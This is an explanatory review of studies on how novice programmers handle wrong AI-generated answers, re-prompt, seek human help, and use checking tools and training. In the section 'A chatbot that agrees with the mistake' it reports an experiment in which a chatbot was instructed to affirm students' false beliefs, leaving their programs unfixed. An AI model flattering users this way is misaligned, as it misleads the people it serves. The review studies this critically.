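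Another way to convey doubt is to show more than one answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people worked on 122 questions that a model had answered with low confidence, and some saw its two leading candidates. Seeing both evidently didn't show them which one to doubt, since they adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Their accuracy was 17 percentage points higher than that of people without this help on the questions the model had right, but not reliably higher on the others.

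These experiments all concern whether people accept an answer. A student who has seen the answer fail a test has already rejected it, so a hedge about that answer adds nothing. To affect the next prompt, a hedge would have to be about whether another attempt will work, and none of the experiments tested that kind.

### A chatbot that agrees with the mistake

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user believes, even when the belief is false. It can make a wrong answer convincing because the answer matches what the user already thought. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested its effects on 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student debugged two short programs, one predicting which people have high incomes and the other predicting the quality of wines. The researchers had planted four conceptual faults in each. Those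 in the income program included data in which one group outnumbered the other ten to one, and a model that fitted its training data too closely (overfitting).

Students first wrote down what they thought was wrong. They then had 10 to 15 minutes with a chatbot, which was sycophantic for one program and less sycophantic for the other. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's misconceptions from a separate model that had seen the solutions. The researchers instructed only the sycophantic chatbot to support the student's beliefs, and the other tended to correct them. For example, if a student asked how to fix underfitting in the income program, which was actually overfitting, the sycophantic chatbot would typically suggest a fix for underfitting, while the other would correct the student.

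The researchers scored each repaired program on a scale where 0% is the faulty original and 100% is a version with all four faults fixed. Students averaged 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely, and some students made their programs worse.

Students also rated 12 statements about each program, from certainly false to certainly true, before and after. The less sycophantic chatbot shifted their confidence towards the truth, mainly on points where they had been wrong, while the sycophantic one barely changed their wrong beliefs. The number of statements students got right didn't differ reliably, so the effect was on their confidence.

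Students expressed misconceptions in a similar share of their messages to both chatbots and relied on both to a similar degree. But 47% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot ended with the student acting on unhelpful advice, compared with 3% for the other. One student asked a question based on a misconception, received code that confirmed it, and spent several messages trying to get that code to run. New error messages may have made this look like progress, but the code addressed a problem the program didn't have. The student later said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

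Few students noticed the sycophancy. When asked to compare the chatbots, 12 reported no difference, five mentioned something unrelated, such as formatting or tone, and seven described agreeableness or a lack of other ideas. Students rated both chatbots similarly for helpfulness and reliability, although they noticed that the less sycophantic one offered more alternatives and that their program improved more with it. Correcting a student could even reduce trust in the chatbot. One student rejected a correct warning about overfitting and later rated the chatbot as unreliable for having given it.

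The experiment compared a chatbot told to agree with everything against one given a list of the user's misconceptions, prepared with access to the solutions. Ordinary chatbots have neither the instruction nor the list, so the gap between 49% and 5% is likely larger than the harm from sycophancy in everyday use. The effect also depended on students revealing their beliefs. In pilot sessions, the two chatbots gave similar answers to open requests such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", so the researchers asked students to start from their own hypotheses. Explaining one's thinking is normally good practice, but it becomes risky with a sycophantic model.

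*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar link in a task where people ranked items for survival in an emergency. People whose first ranking was worse got worse advice, and advice that repeated more of their errors was worse. The second finding is partly true by definition, since a list with more wrong items is a worse list. A lesson in AI literacy did not significantly change the accuracy of the final rankings.

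### Blaming the prompt

Many of Bo and colleagues' students noticed that one session had gone worse than the other and blamed themselves. One thought they had asked the sycophantic chatbot uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. A third noticed that it "just validated" their ideas but said their own prompting could have been the reason. Yet the students had prompted both chatbots in much the same way, and the sessions differed because the researchers had made the chatbots behave differently.

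Users who blame their own wording for each failure keep trusting the model, and rewording the prompt becomes the natural next step. This habit is understandable, since most prompts in the Codex cycles did lack information. But someone who always suspects the prompt never concludes that the model can't do the task.

The evidence for this explanation is a handful of interview remarks. A better test would be to tell some stuck students, truthfully, that their prompt already contains all the necessary information, and see whether they stop rewording it.

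### Wanting to give up on ChatGPT

If trust keeps people prompting, bad answers should eventually make them stop. In *Should I Give Up Now?*, Tie, Yao and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students and five professional developers use ChatGPT to rebuild a web page from an example, without a time limit. All of the students could program, although most had done little web development, so they were better equipped than students in a first programming course to judge the code or carry on without help.

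Afterwards, 17 of the 26 said they had wanted to give up on ChatGPT at some point. The odds of this were 11 times as high with unhelpful responses as with helpful ones, and about three times as high with partly helpful ones. The probabilities differ by less. For example, if 20% of people wanted to give up after a helpful response, 11 times the odds would mean that 73% did after an unhelpful one, which is less than four times as many.

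The figure of 11 is less reliable than it looks. The researchers asked participants about giving up only once, at the end of the session, and applied each answer to the whole session. They checked the answers against the recordings, but the regression can't show that a particular bad response came before the wish to stop. Its 302 data points come from only 26 people. The researchers also classed a response as unhelpful when the participant deleted all of its code or started again, and a person who does that is already losing patience.

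Each additional prompt was associated with 17% lower odds of wanting to give up, so four more prompts would roughly halve the odds. People may become more committed because they don't want to waste the effort they have already put in. But people who give up stop prompting, so a low prompt count can be a result of giving up rather than a cause. Impatient people may also quit first, which would lower the quitting rate among those who remain even if nobody became more committed. A model's repair rate can fall for a similar reason, when the easy problems drop out first.

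The study can't distinguish between these readings. Doing so would require a record of each person's willingness to continue after every prompt, or an experiment that randomly varied how many bad answers people got before a good one. The interviews offer little evidence that commitment grew. One developer felt that repeated attempts were "wasting time on something that doesn't work", and others said further prompting had become repetitive.

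Tie and colleagues later repeated the study with six professionals and GPT-5.1. The professionals encountered fewer failures but responded to them in the same ways and gave up at similar points, usually after several incomplete or unresponsive answers.

### Re-prompting without much trust

Trust may not explain why novices keep prompting after wrong answers. Participants in Tie and colleagues' study mostly rated ChatGPT's helpfulness between 3 and 5 out of 5, and some who wanted to give up on it kept prompting. A computer science student in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) noticed that an AI tutor had accepted a wrong answer, called the mistake "expected", and supposed that AI doesn't remember much. People who already expect an AI to make errors learn little about it from another one.

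Sending another prompt can be reasonable even when it is unlikely to work. If writing the program by hand would take a student 20 minutes and another prompt takes one minute, the prompt is worth sending whenever its chance of success is above one in 20. A student could consider the model quite unreliable and still be right to try again. Trying again becomes a mistake when several rewordings have failed and the chance of success has dropped well below one in 20, but the next prompt still takes only a minute and seems as worthwhile as before. To notice the drop, a student needs some idea of why the earlier attempts failed, which novices tend not to have.

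For a beginner who couldn't write the program alone, re-prompting may look better than the alternative even if it has only a very small chance of working. This possibility is the strongest reason to doubt that teaching distrust would end the loop. Some people in Tie and colleagues' study stopped because they had run out of things to try. One student gave up after saying, "I don't know how else to prompt it". Seven participants settled for results they weren't satisfied with. Only two of the 21 students turned to a source outside ChatGPT, such as a web search, while the professionals did so more readily.

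## Why few learners turn to a person

Escalation means taking a problem from the AI model to a person, such as a teacher, a teaching assistant or an experienced peer. To escalate, learners have to recognise that they are stuck, judge that the model won't help, find someone who can, and describe the problem to them.

Each step towards asking a person for help can fail. Learners may not realise they are stuck if every attempt brings a new error message, because that looks like progress. Those who blame their own wording will expect the next prompt to work better, and some who lose faith in one chatbot switch to another. The right person may be asleep or busy with other students. Learners who can't tell a model what is wrong will also have trouble telling a teacher. *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences* (Hou, Mettille and colleagues, 2024) describes this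 as a paradox, since students have to know what they don't know before they can ask about it. A vague description probably does less harm with a teacher, who can look at the screen and ask questions.

Students treated teachers as a last resort even before chatbots. For *Patterns of Academic Help-Seeking in Undergraduate Computing Students*, Doebling surveyed 138 students and interviewed 15 before ChatGPT existed. The students commonly started with online resources, then asked peers, and went to instructors only if necessary. A web search eventually runs out of new results, which pushes students to ask a person, but a chatbot can always produce another answer.

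### An instructor at the click of a button

The most direct measurement of escalation comes from a course that made escalating very easy. In *Closing the Loop*, Phung, Brooks and colleagues (2026) added a hint system to a four-week online course in Python for data science, part of a University of Michigan master's degree. For each question, students could request one planning hint, three debugging hints and one hint on improving their code, all written by GPT-4o. If they rated a hint unhelpful, they could send the problem to an instructor, who saw their code, their comments and the failed hint, but not their name. The system warned that a reply could take up to 24 hours.

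Of the 82 students, 71 (87%) requested hints, 673 in all. They rated 146 of these hints (22%) unhelpful but sent only 16 of the 146 (11%) to the instructor. Nine students sent all 16, which were all debugging hints, the type that students most often found unhelpful (26%).

With the button, students didn't have to find a person to ask, and because their code was attached, they had less to explain. Anonymity should also have reduced the fear of looking foolish. Students who clicked "unhelpful" had noticed that the hint hadn't worked, yet about nine times out of ten they didn't go on to ask an instructor. Time is the most obvious remaining obstacle. A hint arrived in about 20 seconds, while an instructor's reply took 13.5 hours on average. The instructor was offline for most of that time, and replies took only about 18 minutes once the instructor had opened the request.

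One of the study's researchers read the work of the nine students who had escalated at least once and classified what was wrong with the 46 hints they had rated unhelpful. These students escalated 54% of the incorrect hints, which implies seven out of 13. They escalated nine of the other 33 (27%), which were too thin, missed the student's main problem or were hard to understand. Phung and colleagues suggest that students take an incorrect hint as a sign that the problem is too hard for the model. That is plausible, but the study didn't ask students why they did or didn't escalate, and a gap this large could easily arise by chance in so small a sample. The analysis also leaves out the other 100 unhelpful hints, which went to students who never escalated.

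By the same criteria, only seven of the instructor's 16 replies were of high quality. Only one of the seven replies that followed an incorrect hint was good, compared with six of the other nine, so the problems the model got wrong were apparently hard for the instructor too. The instructor also had no clear way to continue the conversation and ask what a student meant.

### Burden, judgement and queues

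Most courses have no such button, and asking a person takes more effort and nerve. Hou and colleagues surveyed 47 computing students in 2023 and interviewed eight others. Of those surveyed, 32 felt comfortable asking ChatGPT for help and 31 felt comfortable asking a teaching assistant or instructor in private, but only 22 felt comfortable asking in front of other students. Students seem to mind being heard by their classmates more than asking a teacher, which is a problem in a crowded lab.

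The interviews suggest that asking a person for help gets harder with each question. One student said he would feel bad about asking a friend five more times and might stop. He also tried to keep favours roughly even. But with ChatGPT, he pressed the regenerate button over and over without changing his question. A stuck novice is likely to need several rounds of help, and asking again doesn't get harder with a chatbot as it does with a friend.

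In Penney, Acharya and colleagues' *Outcomes, Perceptions, and Interaction Strategies of Novice Programmers Studying with ChatGPT* (2025), 20 novices studied a programming concept with either ChatGPT or a human tutor over a chat app. They distrusted ChatGPT's accuracy but preferred it for basic questions because asking it made them less anxious. However, students with a human tutor gave more background about their problem and got more targeted explanations, so talking to a person may draw out some of the information that students leave out of their prompts.

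Students who need teachers' help the most may also be more likely to avoid asking for it. Penney and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 226 students in which higher performers sought help in person more often, while lower performers relied more on online options such as discussion boards.

Queues put off students who are willing to ask. Gao, Lynch and Heckman, in *Too long to wait and not much to do*, modelled how long programming students would wait for help in online office hours and found that most would cancel their request after 49 minutes. Only 21% saved any new code to the course's system while they waited. The Michigan students waited much longer, but they went on coding after all 16 escalations, and in a quarter of cases they solved the problem before the reply came. They also asked for more AI hints about half the time, so escalating didn't necessarily mean giving up on the model.

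Students can believe that people give better help and still not seek it. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), a study of cybersecurity students, most rated an AI tutor worse than human teaching assistants on every measure. They still sent it 142,526 queries, although 57.3% cut back or stopped using it during the semester.

### Friends who answer with ChatGPT

Learners usually turned to peers after searching the internet and before asking an instructor, but that step may be disappearing. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (Hou, Man and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the 2023 survey, reports interviews with 17 computing students at seven North American universities. Thirteen said that AI now came between them and the peers they asked for help. Friends pasted in ChatGPT's answer or told them to ask it themselves. One student who never used AI still got AI-generated code whenever she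 asked a friend for a hint.

A student who asks a friend for help may therefore end up back with the model. The friend may write a better prompt, but a student who has already tried the model several times has little to gain from being told to try it again. Being told this may also make them less willing to ask a friend next time.

Seven of the 17 mentioned shame or stigma about using AI, and some felt uneasy about using it in front of professors even when the rules allowed it. That could also make it harder to ask a person for help. A student whose program came from a chatbot would have to show a teacher code they can't explain, and might prefer to send another prompt.

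Eleven students had noticed changes in their wider community, including class Discord groups where hardly anyone talked any more. Hou and colleagues call these accounts anecdotal. Two of the students also said AI got them unstuck faster, so the groups may be quieter partly because some questions no longer need a person.

*When GenAI Arrived, Forum Participation Fell* (Zahn, Hridi and colleagues, 2026) compared forum records from two North Carolina State University courses over the four semesters before autumn 2023 and the four that followed. Average contributions per student fell by 55% in a first programming course for engineers and by 17% in a second course, mainly for computer science students. In the second course, students with low grades posted significantly less than those with high grades in the later period, but not in the earlier one. The comparison can't show that AI caused either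 change. Both courses also switched to different forum software in autumn 2024, and the second course's two quietest semesters came after the switch.

### Office hours and email since chatbots arrived

Office hours have become quieter in some places too. Ellis, Farghally and colleagues (2026), in *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)*, report figures for a second programming course at Virginia Tech. Dividing their counts by enrolment gives these averages:

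| Semester | Students | Office-hours visits per student | Forum posts per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 571 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Autumn 2024 | 597 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| Spring 2025 | 480 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Autumn 2025 | 442 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

Office-hour visits halved while the course still didn't permit AI, and recovered slightly in the first semester that allowed it. But students that semester could only look through their marked tests at office hours, so the recovery is weak evidence of where they went when they were stuck. In written reflections, some students described choosing people over AI. One wrote that a chatbot "took me down a rabbit hole", and others recommended asking a teaching assistant first.

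*Computing Students' Help-Seeking Approaches and Behavior Throughout the Curriculum* (Ko, 2026) followed eight courses at two universities over four years and found a downward trend in the use of course help, though not everywhere. AI is not the only proposed cause. Academics quoted in Times Higher Education's *Death of office hours ‘damaging student-tutor relationships’* (2025) also blame growing class sizes and students' part-time jobs.

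Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors build AI tutors and other tools for their own courses in a large trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. After the trial, six of the 25 instructors who had used the tools mentioned changes in how students used human support. One reported fewer emails about course logistics and fewer visits to office hours. The trial didn't count emails or visits, so the evidence is limited to what instructors noticed.

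One small experiment tested whether access to a chatbot reduces requests for human help. Ocay and Rodrigo (2025), in *An Exploration of the Impact of Using ChatGPT on Students' On-Task Performance*, gave 62 first-year students in the Philippines 40 minutes to build a calculator app. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, and the rest had slides, documents and videos. By their own count, students with ChatGPT asked a teacher for help 0.16 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for the others. This is about five requests in total from the ChatGPT group and 40 from the other group, though a few students probably made many of the 40. More of the ChatGPT students also reported finishing the task, so they may simply have needed less help.

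### When another prompt stops being worthwhile

If a prompt takes one minute and getting help from a person takes 20, another prompt saves time on average only if its chance of success, *p*, is above 5%. This is the same break-even point as for writing the program by hand. All these numbers are assumed, and the calculation supposes that the person always solves the problem.

Each failure should lower the student's estimate of *p*. Suppose the student starts out 80% confident that rewording can solve this problem at all. If it can, each attempt has a 40% chance of success. If it can't, perhaps because the student has misread the task, every attempt will fail. After *n* failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

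p = 0.4 × (0.8 × 0.6ⁿ) / (0.8 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.2)

The term 0.6ⁿ is the chance of failing *n* times in a row when rewording can work. The formula gives 32% for the first attempt, 18.5% after three failures, 6.3% after six and 4.0% after seven. The student should therefore send a seventh prompt but not an eighth.

The answer changes with the cost of human help:

| Cost of human help | Chance of success needed | Ask a person after |
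|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20% | 3 failures |
| 20 minutes | 5% | 7 failures |
| 1 hour | 1.7% | 9 failures |
| 13.5 hours | 0.12% | 15 failures |

Embarrassment can be counted in the same table as lost time. If asking feels as bad to a student as losing another 40 minutes, help that takes 20 minutes is like losing an hour, and the student will go through two more failures before asking.

The last row is too pessimistic because it counts the entire average wait in the Michigan course as lost time. A student who can do something else after sending a request loses only the few minutes it takes to write it, so the first row is more accurate. Slow help is therefore a reason to ask early, and the student can keep prompting while waiting. The instructor will sometimes answer a question the student has already solved.

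If nobody is available to help, the alternative to another prompt is to leave the problem unsolved. In that case, a student who values a solution at two hours of work should give up after 11 failures.

The result also depends on the student's starting beliefs. If the student is 50% confident, rather than 80%, that rewording can work, and help again takes 20 minutes, the student should ask after four failures. If each attempt has only a 20% chance of success when rewording can work, the limit rises from seven failures to 12. The limit is higher for a less reliable model because failures are common even when rewording can work, so each one is weaker evidence that it can't.

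These limits are probably too generous for a student stuck in a loop. The formula treats every attempt as a new chance, but swapping in a synonym produces nearly the same prompt. It also counts only minutes and leaves out anything the student might learn from a person. A prompt that adds a missing requirement is different, though, and earlier failures are a poor guide to whether it will work.

### Whether students escalate too little

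The low escalation rate in Michigan may have been sensible. The instructor's reply took half a day on average and was good less than half the time. Students could resubmit their assignments, and most ended up with full marks, so they must have got past most of their problems. An unhelpful hint may also have been a minor annoyance that didn't stop them from continuing.

Li and colleagues' trial partly supports this view. Exam scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations in classes with the instructors' AI tools, even though some instructors saw less of their students. One student was glad not to have to visit office hours for "every single minuscule question". If most of the lost visits are of that kind, nobody loses much, and teachers have more time for students who are really stuck.

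But full marks don't show how long students were stuck or whether they understood the solution, and average exam scores can rise even if some students fall behind. The drop in forum posts among weaker students at North Carolina State is a reason to check. In the Michigan course, 12 of the 16 escalated problems were still unsolved when the reply came, so at least some students had been right to ask. Phung and colleagues don't report what happened after the other 130 unhelpful hints. We would be much closer to settling the question if we knew whether those students solved the problem, how long it took, and whether they could solve a similar one later.

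An experiment could better show whether students ask a person for help too seldom. After students had rated two hints on the same question unhelpful, a teaching assistant could contact a random half of them. If those students finished sooner and did better on a later test than the rest, students had been asking too seldom, but if both groups did equally well, carrying on alone had been a reasonable choice. To measure how much of the reluctance comes from the wait, the course could randomly promise students a reply within either ten minutes or a day.

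## Interfaces and exercises that help novices find the fault

Few stuck learners ask another person for help, so much of it has to come from the tool or from earlier practice. A novice may not know that an answer is wrong, what the request left out, or what changed between one answer and the next. Some tools also give novices no way to fix the code directly. Researchers have proposed designs to address each of these obstacles but have tested only some of the designs with users.

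### Tests that show the failure

When a program fails a test, the display can show its result next to the expected one. A student who can't read the code can then see that the program gave 15.4401 instead of 15.44, and can describe that specific error in the next prompt.

The best evidence that such feedback changes behaviour is Jones and colleagues' experiment with the always-wrong chatbot, although it used general questions, not code. But the Codex students found that noticing an error isn't enough to fix it. Pădurean and colleagues suggest requiring students to explain the mismatch between the code and the failed test before they revise the prompt, though nobody has tried this in their course yet.

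Tests can also give false confidence, because passing only shows that the code works on the tested inputs. If the only grocery test had been one item costing 10.00 with no tax, the code without rounding would have passed. Some of the Codex students' prompts passed because they listed the answers to the visible tests.

Someone also has to write the tests. In a course the teacher does this, but a person working alone has to know the right output in advance. Software can generate tests, but Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlowCheck* that such tools often take the expected result from what the code currently does. Given the faulty grocery program, such a tool could write a test that expects 15.4401, and the program would pass.

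### Checking an app by pointing at it

Vir and colleagues built FlowCheck for people who make web apps by prompting and don't read the code. To find out what goes wrong in such apps, they had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the commercial platform Lovable each build a scheduler for workshop speakers, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. Each app went through four scripted stages: building it, adding a feature, restructuring the code and changing a feature. The researchers wrote down the expected behaviour beforehand and checked every version by hand.

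They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and every system. They sorted the failures into five groups:

| Kind of failure | Example | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| The display doesn't match the data | Clicking a thumbnail opened a different image | All three |
| A later prompt removes an earlier rule | Allowing several speakers per slot also let one speaker take several slots | All three |
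| A control does nothing | Dropping a card on the archive area didn't archive it | Claude, DeepSeek |
| A change breaks an old feature | Cards stopped showing their status after a redesign | All three |
| The app doesn't save data properly | The speaker list vanished when the page reloaded | Lovable |

A user can easily miss failures like these, because the app runs and looks plausible. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper enters a promotional code and the page shows "Discount applied!", but the total stays the same.

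To check this with FlowCheck, the user opens the app and fills in a rule, roughly "when I do this, these things update", by clicking the Apply button and the cart total. Other rules can require that an action never changes something, or that data survives a reload. FlowCheck turns each rule into a query for CodeQL, a tool that analyses source code without running it. For this rule, the query searches for any path through the button's code that skips the update, and the user sees whether the rule passed or failed. Rules of this kind can fully express and check 11 of the 23 failures.

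To evaluate FlowCheck, the researchers generated four new apps modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack, and wrote 14 to 21 rules for each. They had a coding agent plant 30 subtle faults that broke about half of the rules. FlowCheck flagged all 30 and raised no false alarms. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Pro to find bugs in the same code, using three prompts of increasing detail. Claude did best, finding 26 of the 30 faults with the most detailed prompt, but most results were far lower. The models tended to miss faults that involved several branches or functions. Sometimes a model found a planted fault but dismissed it as intentional.

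The comparison favours FlowCheck because it had the rules that the planted faults broke, while the models had at most a list of features and a checklist of edge cases. Each model was also run only once per prompt. The perfect score shows that FlowCheck translates rules into queries correctly, but not that a novice would think of the right rules. Vir and colleagues plan a user study but have not yet run it.

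Writing a dozen or more rules for a small app is also a lot of work. A model can draft them, but in trials on the shopping app many of the drafts were invalid, mostly because of wrong names or syntax. Even so, writing rules helped the models find more of the seven planted faults. Claude found six instead of five, DeepSeek five instead of three, and Gemini four instead of three. FlowCheck also can't fully check apps that use common frameworks such as React and Vue, because these build the page while the app is running.

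Another limit is that FlowCheck checks where a value comes from but not whether the calculation is right. Suppose the grocery bill program is a web page with a Calculate button, and the user makes a rule that clicking the button must update the total. The page shows 15.4401, and FlowCheck reports a pass. The page would also pass a stricter rule that the total must come from the prices, quantities and tax rate. A user who takes the pass as proof that the total is correct is worse off than one who looks at the total and questions the last two digits.

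### What the request left out

Failed first prompts in the 2024 Auckland labs usually lacked details, and Pădurean and colleagues propose several untested remedies. Teachers could give students a template with blanks for items such as the inputs and the return type, then gradually take it away. Students could also practise by assembling a prompt from ready-made fragments, some of them irrelevant. A checker could warn them about details missing from the prompt before the model writes any code.

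A checker could easily look for the elements that the researchers counted, such as the function's name, inputs and return type, but these may not be the ones that matter. The first grocery prompt could include all of them without mentioning rounding. The checker would then mark the prompt complete, and the student would still see the test fail. It would also flag missing argument names, which the Auckland tests didn't check.

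*Interactive Prompting Assistant* (Le, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks a software request for gaps in meaning while the user is still typing. A small, cheap model processes the text word by word and determines whether to wait, track a possible problem, or call a larger model. The larger model evaluates whether the problem is real and outputs either one question or nothing. In the paper's example, a developer describes how customers pay in an online shop, and the tool shows a question about what should happen if a payment fails.

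With the grocery bill, the student might type that the program should multiply the sum by the tax rate plus one. A question then appears next to the text: "How many decimal places should the total have?" The student sees 15.44 in the example and adds that the total needs two. The first program passes the tests, so the student never sees a failure. This works only if the assistant picks the right question. A question about how to handle an empty shopping list could be just as reasonable, but the answer may make no difference to the tests.

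Le and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 software tasks containing 353 missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirements, with language models playing the authors. In the comparison condition, questions came only after the author had finished writing. When the assistant's questions were added during writing, the authors dealt with 4.5 to 13 percentage points more of the problems, depending on which model played the author. They filled in missing requirements 2.3 to 5 times as often as they repaired ambiguous or contradictory ones.

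The assistant therefore worked mainly as a reminder, which should suit people who know what they want but forget to say it. But a student who has misread the task will answer the questions from the same misreading. Real authors may also tire of the interruptions, unlike simulated ones. If a question takes 30 seconds to answer and a missing detail would otherwise waste ten minutes, asking saves time overall if more than one question in 20 reveals such a detail. An assistant that asks many irrelevant questions could fall below that rate, and users would probably start to ignore it.

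A complete request doesn't guarantee a correct program either. *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (2025) reports that developers often left requirements out of their prompts, and that coding assistants sometimes ignored requirements the developers had stated. A user whose prompt passed a completeness check may therefore keep rewording a requirement that was already clear.

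The model can also restate the request and wait for the user to confirm it, which can expose a misinterpretation before it writes any code. In the planet problem from the Codex experiment, the model might have written that it would treat any name starting with a capital letter as a planet, and the student could have objected. Restating helps less when the prompt omits something. If the prompt leaves out rounding, the restatement will too, unless the model also lists its own assumptions.

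The training program in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2024) has a similar feature. As learners describe an app to a chatbot, a document next to the chat shows each requirement they have stated correctly, in an expert's wording. The researchers tested this feature only together with the rest of the training, so its own effect is unknown.

### What changed between answers

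Students who edit a prompt often can't tell what the edit did. When the Codex students changed a prompt and got the same code back, a display that highlighted differences between the old and new programs would have shown them immediately that nothing had changed.

Resubmitting an unchanged prompt normally looks like gambling, but comparing the answers can also be useful. Differences between the programs show what the description leaves open. Of the 174 students whose strategies Pădurean and colleagues analysed, one reported doing this on purpose. The student resubmitted the same paragraph and studied the different outputs, which "gave me an idea of what the AI wasn't understanding".

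The method fails if every version has the same mistake. If five grocery programs all return the wrong answer, 15.4401, comparing them won't reveal the error. Differences in code are also hard for a novice to interpret, so a display that compared the programs' outputs would probably help more.

Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, gave students a button that sent one question to two models and showed both answers side by side. Students could also restore any saved version of their chatbot's instructions. The study didn't test either feature separately. After trying several models, one high school student concluded that some were more trustworthy than others. That may be true, but it doesn't help locate a fault in a particular answer. People also can't learn which answer to believe just by seeing two, as the earlier experiment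 with a model's two leading candidates suggests.

### Repairing the code or starting again

In a tool that only accepts prompts, a student who spots a wrong symbol has to describe the correction in words and hope that the model changes nothing else. Some students in the 2024 Auckland labs found this frustrating and asked to edit the code themselves. The 2025 version of the platform allowed editing, and students who edited succeeded more often, perhaps because they were more skilled.

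The option to edit is useful because the edits are often small. When the first answer failed because of the prompt or the model's own error, half of the students who edited changed no more than 24 characters. When the researchers had planted the bug, half changed no more than four. Making such a small edit is quicker than writing a prompt if the student knows which characters to change.

For students who don't know whether to repair their request or the code, Pădurean and colleagues propose an interface that asks for a diagnosis first. Before acting, the student would have to choose one of the two repairs and support the choice with something checkable, such as a failed test or a guess about the faulty line. This is the most direct attempt to prevent students from applying the wrong kind of repair, but it is untested. Students who can't diagnose the fault might pick an option at random to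 get past the screen, and the researchers warn that compulsory reflection adds friction.

A reset button clears the conversation, including the failed answers that can mislead the model. It may also lead students to write a new description, because the text box is empty. The Codex website's text box was prefilled, which encouraged students to add to the existing text instead.

The 2024 Auckland tool had a reset button, and students used it. Among those whose first prompt failed, the average number of conversations per task ranged from 1.5 for counting negative numbers to 2.5 for adding binary numbers, or roughly 0.5 to 1.5 resets each. The study doesn't report whether students did better after a reset. The task with the most resets also had the lowest success rate, but the task's difficulty probably explains both.

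### Teaching people to state requirements

Training could reduce the need for special interfaces, if what people learn carries over to ordinary chatbots. The best test of this is a randomised experiment in which Ma and colleagues gave 30 people with little prompting experience one of two 40-minute training sessions. Before and after the training, each person looked at examples of a finished game or chatbot and wrote a prompt to reproduce it.

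The 15 people in the control group watched a tutorial on prompting and then practised with ChatGPT. The other 15 practised describing requirements and received feedback whenever they left something out or got it wrong. A tutor chatbot gave hints, such as asking what belonged at the top of a game board. For some mistakes, learners saw a program based on an overly literal reading of their words. Someone who wrote only that keys should move the pieces in Tetris might get a game in which pieces could also move up. Learners could then see the effect of a gap in their request, which ordinary models often hide by filling it with a sensible guess.

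Scores, which combined the quality of the requirements with the quality of the resulting app, rose from 22% to 41% in the requirements group and by less than one point in the control group. After training, people in the requirements group left out an average of 3.2 requirements, down from 5.6. But they stated slightly more requirements incorrectly (0.7, up from 0.5), so the training improved completeness but not accuracy.

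After writing their final chatbot prompt, participants tried it in ChatGPT and could revise it, so the study recorded what they changed when they saw the result:

| Change to the prompt | Requirements training | Standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a requirement | 8 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Changed only wording or grammar | not reported | 8 of 15 |
| Changed nothing | not reported | 5 of 15 |

Five of the eight requirement changes in the trained group fully succeeded, two helped partly, and one introduced an error. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that training can lead novices to make informative edits instead of empty rewordings in an ordinary tool. In groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 20. The participants also revised their prompts within minutes of the training, so we don't know whether the habit lasts.

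The experiment can't separate the effect of focusing on requirements from the effect of the feedback, since the control group had only ChatGPT's unpredictable answers to learn from. The feedback was correct in about 89% of the cases the researchers checked, but it depended on a list of requirements that experts had written for each app. Such training works for set exercises, but it can't give the same feedback on a learner's own project, because no expert has written requirements for it.

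A shorter lesson had a less certain effect. In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) randomly assigned class sessions to a 45-minute lesson on either prompting or reading code, and analyzed results from 55 engineering students. The prompting lesson taught a template for stating the inputs, the outputs, how the inputs become the outputs, and an example. A student who used the first grocery test as the example would give the model the figure 15.44, which might supply the missing clue even if the student hadn't thought about rounding.

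On a test of eight small problems, the prompting group improved by 10.8 percentage points and the control group by 1.1. The model-based estimate of the difference is about three quarters of a problem, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to one and a half problems, so the lesson may have had no effect. The problems after the lesson were new, but some of the gain may still come from familiarity with the test platform, since only the prompting group had practised on it. Tran and colleagues didn't test the students again later or analyse their prompts, so it is unclear whether students revised their prompts differently after a failure.

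Students' confidence rose much more than their performance. They rated how well they could write prompts, judge a model's output and complete programming tasks with its help. These ratings rose by 35 points out of 100 in the prompting group and by 22 in the control group, whose performance hardly improved. Low initial confidence may explain part of the rise, but students who feel much better at judging output, and are not much better at getting correct code, may check the output less.

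### Practice with deliberately wrong answers

Models solve most beginner exercises correctly, so students get little practice in finding faults unless a teacher adds some. The 2025 Auckland platform added faults to almost every correct program before showing it to students. They could therefore rarely finish a task by prompting alone and had to read and repair some code.

Afterwards, just over half of the students agreed that bugs were easy to locate and fix, and about a third were neutral. Around two thirds said they understood their own code better than code from a model. In written comments, students most often named debugging and understanding code as the benefits. But the study had no comparison group and didn't test learning, so Pădurean and colleagues can't say whether the practice made students better at finding faults. They propose an experiment that compares practice with and without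 planted bugs, then tests students on new problems.

One student took the planted bugs as a sign of a wider problem with language models and suggested that deliberately wrong output encourages people to send more prompts. Students who draw such conclusions from a classroom exercise may become more careful, but they may also reject correct answers.

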